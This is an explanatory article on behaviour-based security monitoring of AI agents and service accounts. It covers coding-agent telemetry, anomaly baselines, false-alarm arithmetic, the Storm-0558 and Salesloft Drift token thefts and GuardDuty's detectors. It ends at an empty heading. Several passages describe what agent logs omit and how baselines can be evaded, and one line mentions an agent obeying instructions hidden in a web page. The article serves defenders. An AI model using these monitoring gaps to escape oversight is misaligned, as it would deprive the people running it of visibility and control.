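# Behaviour-based security monitoring of AI agents: service accounts, agent-run code and false alarms

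## What is monitored, what a baseline is, and why rare attacks bring many false alarms

Behaviour-based security monitoring looks for intrusions into computer systems by comparing what an account, program or machine is doing with what it normally does. The monitoring system collects telemetry, which is records of logins, network traffic, program starts and calls to other services. From past telemetry it builds a baseline, a statistical description of normal activity, and it raises an alert when new activity differs enough from that baseline. Any such departure is an anomaly, whether or not it does harm. For example, a payroll program that contacts a foreign server for the first time is anomalous, but the cause may be either an attacker or an update from the software's supplier.

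Security teams have long applied this method to employees and servers, and more recently to AI agents. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out steps with software tools. For example, it may read files, write and run a script, then query another company's database. Each request to a tool is called a tool call. Agents log in with valid credentials, run code that nobody has seen before and can access many systems within seconds, so some of their normal activity would look like a break-in if it came from an employee's account.

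### One action and the logs it leaves

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, a coding agent whose telemetry Anthropic documents field by field, to find out why last night's build failed. When the developer submits the request, Claude Code can export an event with the time, the session, the user's identifier and the length of the prompt. The event leaves out the prompt's text unless an administrator turns that on. Claude Code also gives the prompt an identifier and includes that identifier in every later event until the next prompt, so an investigator can find everything one request set off.

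The agent then sends the request to the model. The event for this step records the model's name, the duration, the estimated cost and the amount of text sent and received. A separate event can record the model's answer, again without its text by default. Neither event includes the model's reasoning, which Claude Code removes even when an administrator chooses to log the raw traffic with the model. The log therefore shows which steps the agent took but very little about why.

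Suppose the model calls a tool to run a shell command that searches the build output for errors. Claude Code first logs a decision event, which records whether the call was accepted or rejected and whether a setting, an automatic check or a person decided. If a setting decided, the event does not show which one. After the command finishes, Claude Code logs a result event with the tool's name, whether it succeeded, the running time and the size of the input and output. Neither event includes the command itself by default. An administrator can add the command and the tool's arguments, but Claude Code cuts each argument value at 512 characters, and a script that an agent writes to a file is often longer. A tracing feature still in beta can keep more.

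Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability*, describes much the same arrangement in OpenAI's coding agent, which logs tool decisions and results and redacts prompts by default. The reason is privacy, as Anthropic warns that the fuller records can contain the same sensitive material as the session itself. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for agent telemetry from an open-source project, also makes message content optional and gives a similar warning. A security team that accepts the defaults gets an outline of the agent's work and must decide in advance whether to store the rest.

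The search command is also a program, and when it starts, the operating system can log its path, its arguments, the time, the account, and the program that started it. From many such entries, an investigator can draw a process tree, which shows which program started which. This log comes from outside the agent, so errors in the agent's own reporting do not corrupt it. But it has no field for the developer's request, and it records little of what a program does after it starts. If the agent runs a Python script, the entry shows that Python started and the name of the file it opened, but not the code in that file.

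Joining the two logs takes some work because Claude Code does not pass its telemetry settings to the programs it starts. When tracing is on, it does pass them an identifier, but that only helps if the program reads the identifier and reports its own activity, which an ordinary search tool will not do.

Finally, suppose the agent's script fetches a file from a cloud storage service. The service can keep its own log of the identity that made the call, the network address it came from, the operation, the object and the outcome. The log doesn't include the prompt or the process tree, which remain on the developer's machine. Often nothing in the entry distinguishes an agent's call from one made by a person or a scheduled job. The investigator has to match times, addresses and identities across all of these logs, and when an agent makes hundreds of calls a minute, she has many possible matches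 to check.

### Whose name is on the action

Baselines usually attach to identities, such as the one in that last log. A service account is an account that software, rather than a person, uses to log in to other systems. Non-human identity is the wider term for any login that software uses, including service accounts, application tokens and agent identities. A token is a string that proves an identity to a system, and it works for whoever holds it. A service account has no person to answer a login prompt on a phone, so an intruder often needs only a copied token.

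An agent can run under its own identity or its user's. Anthropic states that when a developer starts a Claude Code session, Claude Code uses no separate service account and its events carry the developer's identity. The commands it runs can also use any logins the developer has stored on the machine, in which case the storage service logs the developer's name. A baseline for that account then covers both a person who opens a few files an hour during office hours and an agent that opens several hundred in a minute at any time of day. This makes the range of normal activity wide enough for a theft to fit inside it.

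When an agent works under a shared identity, an investigator may see that it acted but not on whose behalf. When staff call on Claude from a shared channel, it uses one identity that belongs to the organisation, and Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the user fields to find out who made the request. If Claude Code connects with only an access key, its events identify only the installation and the session, unless an administrator adds the user's name.

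For monitoring, a separate identity for each agent looks like the best of these arrangements, because it keeps the human's habits out of the baseline and makes drift, a lasting change in normal behaviour that makes an old baseline wrong, easier to recognise. OpenTelemetry's draft has fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, and a change of version is an obvious reason to suspect that the old baseline no longer applies. A separate identity does not settle who is responsible, though. The company TinyFish objects in its commentary on the draft, *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, that those fields identify the software that ran, while an auditor wants to know who authorised the agent, under what limits, and whether the limits held.

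### Why a permission list cannot judge a valid credential

Most security controls work at the moment of entry. A firewall compares a connection's addresses and type with a set of rules. A permission list specifies which identities may perform which operations on which objects. Both are useful, but neither can distinguish an intruder from a legitimate user if their requests look the same. If an intruder uses a stolen token to request an operation that its owner may perform, the permission list allows it.

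A service account might read 200 customer records each night to prepare a report, and its permission list allows it to read customer records. If a thief uses its token to read two million of them one afternoon, the list permits every read. The list judges one request at a time, so it doesn't consider the signs of misuse, which are the number of reads, the hour, and perhaps the address the requests came from.

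An administrator can add conditions to the permission list, such as tying the token to known addresses, capping reads per hour or making the token expire after ten minutes. These conditions stop some thefts outright, and a short list limits what any thief can reach. Both help less when the misuse comes from the agent itself. For example, an agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page still calls from its usual machine, with its own fresh token, through its approved tools.

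The problem is older than AI agents. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) includes two such cases in its short list of what an intrusion detector should detect: an attacker who uses a stolen password to pose as a legitimate user, and an insider who abuses his own privileges.

### Signatures, rules and baselines

A detector that watches activity after entry can compare it with several kinds of standard. One is a signature, a fixed pattern that identifies a known attack, such as the fingerprint of a particular malicious file. Signatures work fast, and their alerts come with an explanation. But they tend to miss attacks that nobody has catalogued, and someone must keep the catalogue up to date.

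A hand-written behavioural rule describes a kind of conduct rather than a particular attack, for example "alert if a service account that only reads data creates a new user". It can catch an intrusion nobody has seen before if its writer foresaw the conduct. Rules are easy to read and argue about, but the writer sets the limits by guesswork or experience and usually applies the same limits to accounts that behave very differently.

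A learned baseline sets its limits from data. The system observes an account for some weeks to learn how many records it reads, from where, at what hours and in what order, then treats large deviations as suspect. Two hundred reads a night may be normal for one account and alarming for another, and nobody has to write a rule for each. Axelsson saw the appeal of this approach in detecting novel attacks and abuses of privilege that are hard to define in a policy. He also warned that an attacker who proceeds slowly can train the system to treat his activity as normal, which is still a weakness. Baselines also don't measure intent, so an agent given an unusual but legitimate task will depart from its baseline, while a thief who copies 200 records a night through the first account will not.

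The agent's own telemetry does not include any of these standards. Claude Code exports raw events, and Anthropic leaves it to the customer's monitoring system to set baselines, detect anomalies, correlate events across sessions and send alerts.

The learned baseline goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. Her premise was that someone who exploits a weakness in a system will use the system abnormally, so abnormal use can reveal the exploit. In her model, when a subject performs an action on an object, the system writes an audit record with the time, the resources used and any error. It keeps profiles of how each subject normally behaves towards each object, updates them as records arrive, and generates an anomaly record when behaviour does not fit. The model does not depend on any particular operating system or type of attack. The subject was typically a person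 at a terminal, but Denning also allowed for a process acting on a user's behalf, as an AI agent with a borrowed identity does.

Commercial products later adopted the approach under the name user behaviour analytics. In 2015 the research firm Gartner coined the term user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), in which "entity" covers devices, applications, servers and data. Service accounts and agents also count as entities, although a nightly script behaves far more regularly than an agent that plans its own steps.

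### How rarity produces false alarms

Three measures describe how well these detectors work. The detection rate is the share of malicious events that raise an alert. A false positive is an alert raised by a harmless event, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that raise one. Precision is the share of alerts that malicious events raise.

The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with precision. A false-positive rate of 0.1% means that 0.1% of harmless events trigger alerts, not that 99.9% of alerts are genuine. Calculating precision, the fraction of alerts that are genuine, also requires the base rate, which is how common attacks are.

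Write I for an event that belongs to an intrusion and A for an alert. The detection rate is P(A|I), the probability of an alert given an intrusion, and the false-positive rate is P(A|not I). Precision turns the condition round: P(I|A), the probability of an intrusion given an alert. By the definition of conditional probability it equals the probability that an event is both malicious and flagged, divided by the probability that an event is flagged at all. Flagged events are either malicious or harmless, so the denominator has two parts, and the result is Bayes' rule:

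P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / ( P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I) )

Suppose a company's systems produce 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector with a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.001 flags 9 of the malicious events and about 1,000 of the other 999,990. Only 9 of the roughly 1,009 alerts are genuine, so precision is about 0.9%. The formula gives the same answer: (0.00001 × 0.9) / (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.009.

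Improving the detection rate barely raises precision. A detector that caught every attack but had the same false-positive rate would produce 10 genuine alerts among about 1,010, a precision of 1%. Lowering the false-positive rate raises precision far more, as the following figures for the same company show.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision at detection rate 0.9 | Precision at detection rate 0.5 |
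| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | about 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.0001 | about 100 | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| 0.00001 | about 10 | 47% | 33% |
| 0.000001 | about 1 | 90% | 83% |

A detector that catches half of malicious events with a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 has far higher precision than one that catches 90% with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000. It also misses more attacks, so the right trade-off depends on how many alerts analysts can investigate and how much harm a missed attack would do.

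The example also shows why accuracy, the share of events classified correctly, is nearly useless for judging a detector. The detector above is right about 99.9% of the time, but one that never raised an alert would be right 99.999% of the time.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms are the limiting factor in a detector's performance, contrary to earlier thinking. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how common something is in general when judging how likely it is in a particular case. The longer 2000 version gives the example of a 99% accurate medical test for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

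Axelsson imagined a small computer site with a couple of dozen users, 1,000,000 audit records a day and two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. With a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, precision is only 66% even if detection is perfect, and 58% if the detection rate is 0.7. With a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, precision falls to about 2% even with perfect detection, and Axelsson thought nobody would then care when the alarm went off. He had no experiments on security staff to support this. He relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

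Axelsson then compared the requirement with published tests. Several detectors, including anomaly detectors based on simple usage statistics, had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. The best signature detector in an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, came close to what he required, as did methods trained on the sequences of requests that programs make to the operating system. These results are more than 25 years old and reveal little about how a current product performs. Axelsson himself distrusted some of them, since the DARPA test used simulated traffic, and detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. His derivation still applies because it holds for any detector. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher et al., 2022) returned to it and argued that researchers should analyse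 false positives as closely as successful detections.

Axelsson expected the problem to grow because faster computers would produce more records, while intrusions probably would not increase as fast. Agents also produce more records. If the company above adopts agents that raise its traffic to 10,000,000 events a day while malicious events stay at 10, the same detector produces about 10,000 false alerts and its precision drops to 0.09%.

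Precision also depends on what counts as an event. Axelsson grouped his records in tens and acknowledged that the choice was rough. He also conceded that his scenario fits stolen identities less well, since someone who uses another person's account for a while will probably affect many more than ten records. Suppose the company's 1,000,000 daily events fall into 10,000 agent sessions of 100 events each, and all 10 malicious events belong to one session. A detector that judges whole sessions, again with a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.001, would raise about 10 false alerts a day, and its precision would be about 8%. That is still poor, but one analyst could review ten alerts in a morning. However, the false-positive rate could be higher for sessions than for single events, because a session of 100 steps offers 100 chances for something harmless to look odd. Judging sessions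 also requires knowing which events belong together, and the gaps between the agent's log, the operating system's and the remote service's make that difficult.

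## Stolen application credentials at the State Department (2023) and Salesloft Drift (2025)

Two thefts show how well monitoring works when an intruder holds a token that the target system accepts. In 2023 the US State Department caught spies in its email because it had written a rule about which applications normally open its mailboxes. In 2025 thieves used a chat agent's credentials to copy records from hundreds of companies. One of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, learned of the theft from its suppliers.

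### Forged tokens in Exchange Online

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud mail service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel on major cyber incidents, linked the group to the Chinese state in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board counted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts among the victims. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

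The group had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys. A signing key is a secret that a login system uses to mark the tokens it issues, so that other services can check they are genuine. Whoever holds the key can make working tokens for the accounts it covers. This key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Exchange Online checked tokens let the group use it to access work accounts too. When the panel finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the group had got the key.

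Exchange Online therefore treated the intruders as the owners of the mailboxes they opened, so a permission list would have let them in. A rule against foreign logins would also have been unreliable because the group sometimes connected from servers near its targets, probably to blend in with legitimate traffic.

### What the State Department's rule compared

State had access to Exchange Online's MailItemsAccessed log, which records when someone opens items in a mailbox, whatever program they use, and includes an identifier for the application. State's security staff had dealt with odd mailbox access for three years. They had used the log to list every application that opened mailboxes in the department's systems, and they wrote rules that raised an alert when an application used the mail service in a way that was unusual for it. They called the rule that caught Storm-0558 "Big Yellow Taxi".

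On 15 June 2023 the State Department noticed anomalies in access to its mail, and the next day an analyst saw several Big Yellow Taxi alerts. The access looked wrong because the log entries carried the identifier of an application that did not normally open mailbox items in the department, according to *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), an advisory from the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency.

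This comparison is simple. A person decided to monitor the application, and the list of usual applications came from the log. The comparison needs no estimate of how much mail an official reads in a day and no anomaly score of the kind that cloud providers calculate from learned baselines.

The rule had raised false alarms before, and the Cyber Safety Review Board notes that the June activity could have passed for normal. State's analysts gave the alert moderate priority but investigated it and contacted Microsoft the same day, a Friday. By Monday they had established that an intruder had opened six accounts, some belonging to staff preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing. They later found seven more.

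The number of earlier false alarms is unknown, so nobody outside the department can calculate the rule's precision. Axelsson warned that false alarms can lead analysts to ignore alerts, but that had evidently not happened here. The rule also detected the intrusion quickly. State told the FBI that the intruder had been in its mailboxes since 13 June, two or three days before the alerts.

Despite the alert, State could not shut the intruder out, because the faulty key and the faulty check both belonged to Microsoft. Microsoft at first assumed the cause was ordinary credential theft or a compromised device. It recognised the forged tokens on 26 June, ten days after State's call.

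### Why other victims could not have run it

Only customers who paid for Microsoft's premium audit service received the MailItemsAccessed log. The State Department had it through its G5 licence for government agencies, but few if any of the other victims had bought the equivalent. CISA and the FBI knew of no other log that would have revealed the activity. CISA later imitated the intrusion with its own tokens and concluded that the group could not have taken the mail without generating entries in the MailItemsAccessed log.

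Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that it was a victim, and at first dated the theft to 21 June. Using audit logs that Microsoft supplied later, investigators dated the first access to 6 June. Commerce could not fully check either date. Microsoft turned on the premium log for victims once it had identified them, but the log recorded only activity from then on, and Microsoft had not kept earlier entries for customers without the licence.

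British victims lacked the log too. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber agency, could not verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity. On Microsoft's initial advice, it wrongly suspected that the intruder was stealing tokens from users' devices, and it spent the first two days of its investigation collecting as many of those devices as it could.

Buying the licence would not have been enough. The log is very large, few organisations analysed it in detail, and the Cyber Safety Review Board thought smaller ones would struggle to do so. A list of usual applications also takes time to build. A department that first switched on the log during the intrusion would have had no list to check the intruder's application against, and might have counted it as normal. The Board recommended that cloud providers give customers logs of all access to their business data at no extra charge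 and keep those logs for at least six months.

Other organisations can now start from a public detection rule, Elastic's *M365 Exchange Mailbox Accessed by Unusual Client* (2023). The security company wrote it a month after State's discovery and last updated it in September 2026. The rule raises an alert when a user's mailbox is opened in an application that user does not typically use, whereas State's comparison, as the advisory describes it, covered the whole department.

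The narrower comparison catches more. Suppose half the staff use a certain phone app for mail. If a thief uses that app to read the mail of someone who has never used it, Elastic's rule will flag the access, but a department-wide list will not. Elastic's rule will also fire when an employee changes mail programs, which Elastic names as a source of false positives. Neither version helps if the thief uses the victim's usual application, and Elastic warns that attackers do abuse Microsoft's own applications to read mail without raising suspicion.

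### How the Drift tokens worked, and who misused them

Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors contact the company. Drift used OAuth tokens to connect to Salesforce, the cloud service where Cloudflare keeps its customer records and support cases. OAuth is a standard that lets a company authorise one application to act in another without sharing a password. The company approves the connection once, and from then on the application presents a token.

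Salesloft said an intruder had access to its account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, from March to June 2025, SecurityWeek reported. The intruder then entered Drift's systems at Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, and took the tokens for customers' connections, according to a statement CyberScoop quoted. Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the account of the thefts by Google's threat intelligence group. From 8 August to at least 18 August 2025, the thieves used the stolen tokens to log in to one company's Salesforce system after another and export large amounts of data. They then searched the data for passwords and access keys that might open other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially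 affected organisations. The thieves also used tokens for a separate Drift email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

The headline of CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* accurately links the thefts to a "third-party AI agent", but it could be misread as saying that the chat agent misbehaved. In the accounts from Google and Cloudflare, people took the agent's tokens and presented them to Salesforce from their own servers, using their own programs. Monitoring every conversation and tool call of the agent would not have detected the theft, because it did not pass through the agent. Larsen and colleagues point out that Salesforce's software was not at fault either.

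### Five days in Cloudflare's Salesforce system

Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of its own case, with times given to the second. The thief first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on the evening of 12 August and ran the main export on the morning of 17 August.

Cloudflare did not publish a profile of the connection's normal behaviour, so the table uses an assumed one based on what a website chat agent needs. In this profile, the connection comes from Salesloft's servers, uses Salesloft's software, and reads or creates a few records at a time. All times are UTC.

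| Departure | What the thief did | First seen | Relation to the main export |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network origin | Logged in from an address at Amazon Web Services, and on the last day from one at DigitalOcean, another cloud provider | 12 August, 22:14:08 | about 109 hours before |
| Type of query | Asked for a list of every kind of record in the system, and later counted accounts, contacts and users | 12 August, 22:14:09 | about 109 hours before |
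| Volume | Ran a broad query on support cases that returned a large response, and later exported the text of the cases in bulk | 13 August, 19:33:11 | about 88 hours before |
| Client software | Used general-purpose Python tools and a program that identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher" | no times published | unknown |
| Deletion of traces | Deleted the export job | 17 August, 11:15:42 | 24 seconds after it ended |

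An earlier sign appeared outside Salesforce on 9 August, when someone at the same Amazon address tested a token belonging to one of Cloudflare's customers against Cloudflare's own service. The token was invalid, so this single request failed, and nobody had reason to distrust the address at the time.

The thief appears to have been learning his way around Salesforce. On 14 August he studied how Cloudflare's staff handle and escalate cases, then looked up Salesforce's limits on automated requests. Cloudflare believes he did this to stay below them and avoid detection. He returned almost 48 hours later, on 16 August, counted the support cases and left again. On 17 August he logged in from the new address and counted the cases again. He started the export 33 seconds after logging in, and it took three minutes and 22 seconds.

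Some of these departures would have given an analyst stronger evidence than others. The exact address is good evidence if Salesloft publishes which addresses its servers use. The hosting company is poor evidence, because Drift's own systems also ran at Amazon. The name of the client program is useful only when thieves are careless, because a program supplies its own name and a thief can change it to Salesloft's. Legitimate software also deletes finished jobs, so the deletion is suspicious only because a chat agent has little reason to run a bulk export.

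The request on 12 August for a list of every kind of record, made one second after the first login, is perhaps the most interesting of these signals. Software written to create and update support cases normally doesn't need this list, because it is already programmed with the location of those cases. It might still request the list after an update, for example to check which fields a customer has added, so a rule that flags such requests would produce some false alarms.

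### Who noticed

Cloudflare mentions no alert of its own in those five days. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens, and Salesloft posted a notice on its website, but this gave Cloudflare no indication that it was among the victims. Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on 23 August, eleven days after the first login and six days after the export. Cloudflare then disabled the connection, searched the stolen text for credentials and found 104 of its own access tokens, which customers or staff had pasted into support cases. It replaced all of them, saw no sign that anyone had used them, and informed affected customers on 2 September.

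Most of the signals in the table were logged. The thief deleted the job, which removed the main evidence of the export, but Cloudflare reconstructed the export from the remaining logs. Larsen and colleagues confirm that the deletions left the logs intact. It is less clear whether anyone at Cloudflare was receiving those logs while the thief worked. His requests went directly from rented servers to Salesforce and did not need to cross Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare concedes that logs of traffic between two outside suppliers can be difficult to capture, but urges security teams to collect them.

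Other customers may have had fewer logs to examine. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, advised victims to check Salesforce's detailed event logs "if enabled". Google's researchers told them to open a support case with Salesforce to obtain the exact queries the thief had run. The Commerce Department was in a similar position in 2023, when it depended on its supplier to tell it what had happened in its own accounts.

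The suppliers could also see more of the campaign than any one customer could. Both addresses in Cloudflare's timeline and the oddly named client program appear in Google's list of indicators for the whole campaign. A single customer would have seen one unfamiliar program use one connection. Salesforce could have seen it use the same connection at many customers within days, which is much harder to explain as a software update. Larsen and colleagues do not say how the campaign was discovered, so it is unknown whether anyone made that comparison.

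### What a rule for the connection would have needed

The State Department's rule would probably have failed at Cloudflare. It looked for applications that did not normally open the data, but the Salesforce logs showed Drift, which normally did. A rule about network addresses might have caught the Drift thief at his first login, but it would have been weaker against Storm-0558, which used servers near its targets. Which log field reveals an intruder depends on how he got in. Storm-0558 forged tokens and left an unusual application identifier in the log, while the Drift thief copied a real token and so appeared under Drift's usual identifier.

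Microsoft could have caught the forged tokens without knowing anything about normal behaviour, by keeping a record of every token it issued and rejecting any token not on it. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Google does this as far as possible. The same check would have accepted the tokens stolen from Drift, because they had been properly issued and would have been on the record.

The remaining expectations concern the connection itself, and they can be narrow for a chat agent's account because no employee shared it. A security team could have written down in an afternoon that the account connects from Salesloft's addresses, reads a few cases and contacts at a time, and never runs a bulk export. A general rule such as "alert on large exports by any account" would also fire for the finance team's monthly report and for every backup. The narrow rule would fire only when Salesloft changed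 something or someone else used the token, so it would produce few false alarms.

Narrow rules matter here because the thief left few traces. Cloudflare's timeline lists only about twenty actions inside Salesforce over the five days, though it mentions further queries without itemising them. One bulk export can copy a whole collection of cases but appear in the log as a single job, so a detector that looks for a sustained rise in activity may miss it. Axelsson, by contrast, expected stolen identities to leave longer trails than other intrusions.

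An alert on the bulk export would have come too late to stop it, since few teams can investigate and disconnect a supplier in three minutes. An alert on the first login would have left more than four days to respond. State took three days to confirm its intrusion. At that pace, Cloudflare would have confirmed this one on the evening of 15 August, too late to stop the broad query of 13 August but well before the main export.

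If the security team is sure of an expectation, it could ask Salesforce to enforce it instead of just raising an alert when it is broken. Cloudflare now recommends that companies restrict outside connections to known addresses and tie sessions to their legitimate holder. With an address restriction, Salesforce would have refused the thief's login, and there would have been no alert to triage. The drawback is that when the supplier moves to new servers, the chat agent stops working until somebody updates the list, whereas an alert would have taken an analyst a few minutes to handle. Blocking still looks like the better choice for network addresses, because a supplier knows in advance when its addresses will change and can announce it.

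It would not have been enough, though. The thieves had stolen the tokens from inside Drift's own systems at Amazon. If they could have sent their requests to Salesforce from there, the address would have been correct, and the client software might have been too. The only unusual behaviour left to detect would have been what they requested and how much of it they took.

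## How cloud providers model the normal behaviour of a service account

A security team could write rules for Drift's connection by hand, but a large company may have thousands of service accounts, too many to write rules for each. Amazon, Microsoft and Google therefore sell detectors that learn an account's normal behaviour from its logs. The companies do not publish the full calculation. The following small example shows how such a detector can work, though it is not any provider's formula.

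### Building a baseline by hand

A security team models a service account's normal behaviour from its past calls to a cloud service. The team first chooses which features of each call to compare, such as the type of call (for example "read a file" or "create a user"), the network it came from and the client program that sent it. A useful feature stays fairly stable in normal use and is likely to change when someone else takes over the account. A serial number is useless because it differs for every call, and the account's name is useless because it stays the same when a thief uses the account's token.

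The team then counts how often each value has occurred. Say each feature has 50 possible values. Dividing a count by 10,000 would give an estimate of its probability, but anything the account had never done would get a probability of zero, as if it were impossible. To avoid this, the team adds one to every count, which is called smoothing. With 50 values the total rises by 50, so the estimate becomes:

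p = (count + 1) / 10,050

The score for each feature is −log2 p, measured in bits. Each extra bit means that the value is half as likely.

| Value in the new call | Times seen before | Estimated probability | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The account's most common call type | 6,000 | 0.597 | about 0.7 bits |
| A rare call type | 2 | 0.0003 | about 11.7 bits |
| A network the account has never used | 0 | 0.0001 | about 13.3 bits |

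A call's score is the sum of its features' scores. The account's most common call, made from its usual network with its usual program, scores below 1 bit. The same call from a network never seen before scores about 14 bits. The team chooses a threshold, say 12 bits, and investigates calls that score above it.

A high score only means that the call is rare. Even if the estimates are exact, a value with a probability of one in 10,050 will appear about 100 times in a million harmless calls.

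### Features that go together

Adding the scores is the same as multiplying the probabilities. The product is the probability of the whole call only if the features are independent (one feature gives no information about another), which is rare in real logs.

Suppose 100 of the account's 10,000 calls came from a backup program that runs on its own network. The program and the network each score about 6.6 bits, so the pair scores about 13.3, as much as a network the account has never used. But the two always appear together, so adding their scores counts the same fact twice. The pair should score about 6.6 bits, because it makes up 1% of past calls.

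The opposite error, a low score for an unusual call, is more dangerous. Suppose half of the calls are reads from one network and half are writes from another. Each operation and each network then scores about 1 bit. A write from the first network has never happened and might mean that an attacker has taken over the program there, but it scores only about 2 bits, the same as a normal call.

The team could count pairs of values instead. There are 2,500 possible pairs of call type and network, so with the same smoothing a never-seen pair scores log2(12,500), or about 13.6 bits, and the strange write stands out. But adding a third feature gives 125,000 possible combinations, far more than 10,000 calls can cover, so many harmless combinations would also be new. A machine-learning model can instead learn which values tend to occur together.

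### Similar accounts and old data

An account's own history cannot show whether similar accounts have changed in the same way. Suppose an account starts making calls from a network it has not used before, and the company has 20 similar accounts that have made 200,000 calls in total, 4,000 of them from that network. The network scores 13.3 bits on the account's own smoothed counts but only 5.6 bits on those of the similar accounts. Perhaps the company has opened a new data centre and this account was the last to move. The comparison depends on choosing suitable peers. Accounts that run the same program are good peers, but a payroll script and a web server have little in common even if they belong to the same department.

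Older calls also need to count for less, or a habit from three years ago would matter as much as one from last week. The team might halve all counts every 30 days. If the account stops making its most common call but makes enough other calls to keep the total at 10,000, that call's count falls from 6,000 to about 94 after 180 days. Its score rises from 0.7 bits to 6.7.

Fading the counts doesn't help if the account stops making calls altogether, because all the counts shrink together and their proportions barely change. After 180 days of inactivity, the call it used to make most often would score only 1.1 bits. An attacker who found the account's token and repeated its old calls would look almost normal, so a detector needs a separate rule for dormant accounts.

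### Amazon GuardDuty

GuardDuty, the threat-detection service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), bases its machine-learning alerts about identities on management events from CloudTrail, AWS's log of API calls. Management events record operations such as listing servers, creating an access key or changing a setting. Calls that read stored files go into a separate class of log, which GuardDuty analyses if the customer has turned on its storage protection.

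In AWS, software usually logs in as a user or a role (an identity that several programs can take on). GuardDuty's model uses who made a request, where it came from and which operation it was for. Each identity's profile includes the network operator, the client program and the storage bucket (a container for files), according to AWS's *Finding details*. GuardDuty also keeps a profile for each bucket and for the whole AWS account, which holds a customer's resources and identities. An alert can therefore show that a network is new both to one identity and to everyone else in the AWS account. This compares the identity with its peers, but the peer group is broad and may include administrators as well as scripts.

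GuardDuty also learns how often stored files are normally read. It counts certain read calls over the past 24 hours by one identity on one bucket, by that identity on all buckets, and by all identities on that bucket. These counts should expose a sudden bulk download, but not the theft of a single large file, which adds only one to each count.

In *How you can use Amazon GuardDuty to detect suspicious activity*, AWS said in 2021 that GuardDuty's model was based on variational autoencoders. These are neural networks that learn which combinations of features are probable by compressing each example into a few numbers and trying to rebuild it from them. AWS said the model could predict whether an action was normal for a user even if the user had never done it before, whereas the hand-built baseline gives every never-seen value the same score. Such a prediction could prevent a false alarm when,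 for example, an administrator who has managed four kinds of database opens a fifth.

AWS mentions a "training period" in its description of these alerts but does not say how long it lasts. It groups an identity's past calls by whether they were made at least weekly, a few times a month, or less often, so the profile of an established identity presumably covers more than a month.

GuardDuty names each alert after a stage of an attack and gives it a default severity, listed in AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types*. Unusual calls that list or describe resources are Low. Unusual attempts to collect passwords, create access keys or turn off logging are Medium, and unusual copying, deletion or alteration of data is High. The Drift thief began by asking Salesforce for a list of every kind of record, and GuardDuty would rate a comparable request Low. A team that opens only High alerts would not learn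 of such a thief until the thief started copying data.

The alert lists other unusual calls that the same identity made within several minutes and separates those that succeeded from those that failed. Several refused calls in a row may mean that an attacker is testing what a stolen credential can do.

Customers are responsible for responding to GuardDuty alerts. AWS advises that unexpected activity may mean stolen credentials, and a customer can connect an alert to its own program, for example to close a network port. In June 2026, AWS began previewing automated investigations, in which AI examines related activity from the past 90 days and gives a verdict with a confidence score, according to AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty AI-powered investigations accelerate threat response (Preview)* (2026).

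A newer part of GuardDuty, AI Protection, covers calls to AI models. It launched on 14 July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS Security Hub expands coverage to Microsoft Azure* (2026). For each identity and each AWS account, GuardDuty learns which models it calls, through which operation, from which networks and with which client programs. It also learns the average length of the text sent and received. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* states that unusual length raises an alert only if GuardDuty also detects other unusual signals. This should reduce false alarms, for example when an employee summarises a very long contract. Both kinds of alert have a default severity of Low, and AWS gives no learning period for either.

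These baselines are better suited to catching a thief who runs up a model bill than an agent that misuses its tools. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection* describes the learned baselines as covering calls to models, although AI Protection also collects events from AgentCore, an AWS service for running agents. A rule reposted on the site detection.fyi monitors an agent's choices more directly, raising an alert when a model on Amazon's Bedrock service requests a tool that is rare for that caller. A companion rule counts answers that request tools, though a request doesn't prove that the tool ran. Tracing the code that an agent then runs requires operating system records.

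### Microsoft Entra ID Protection

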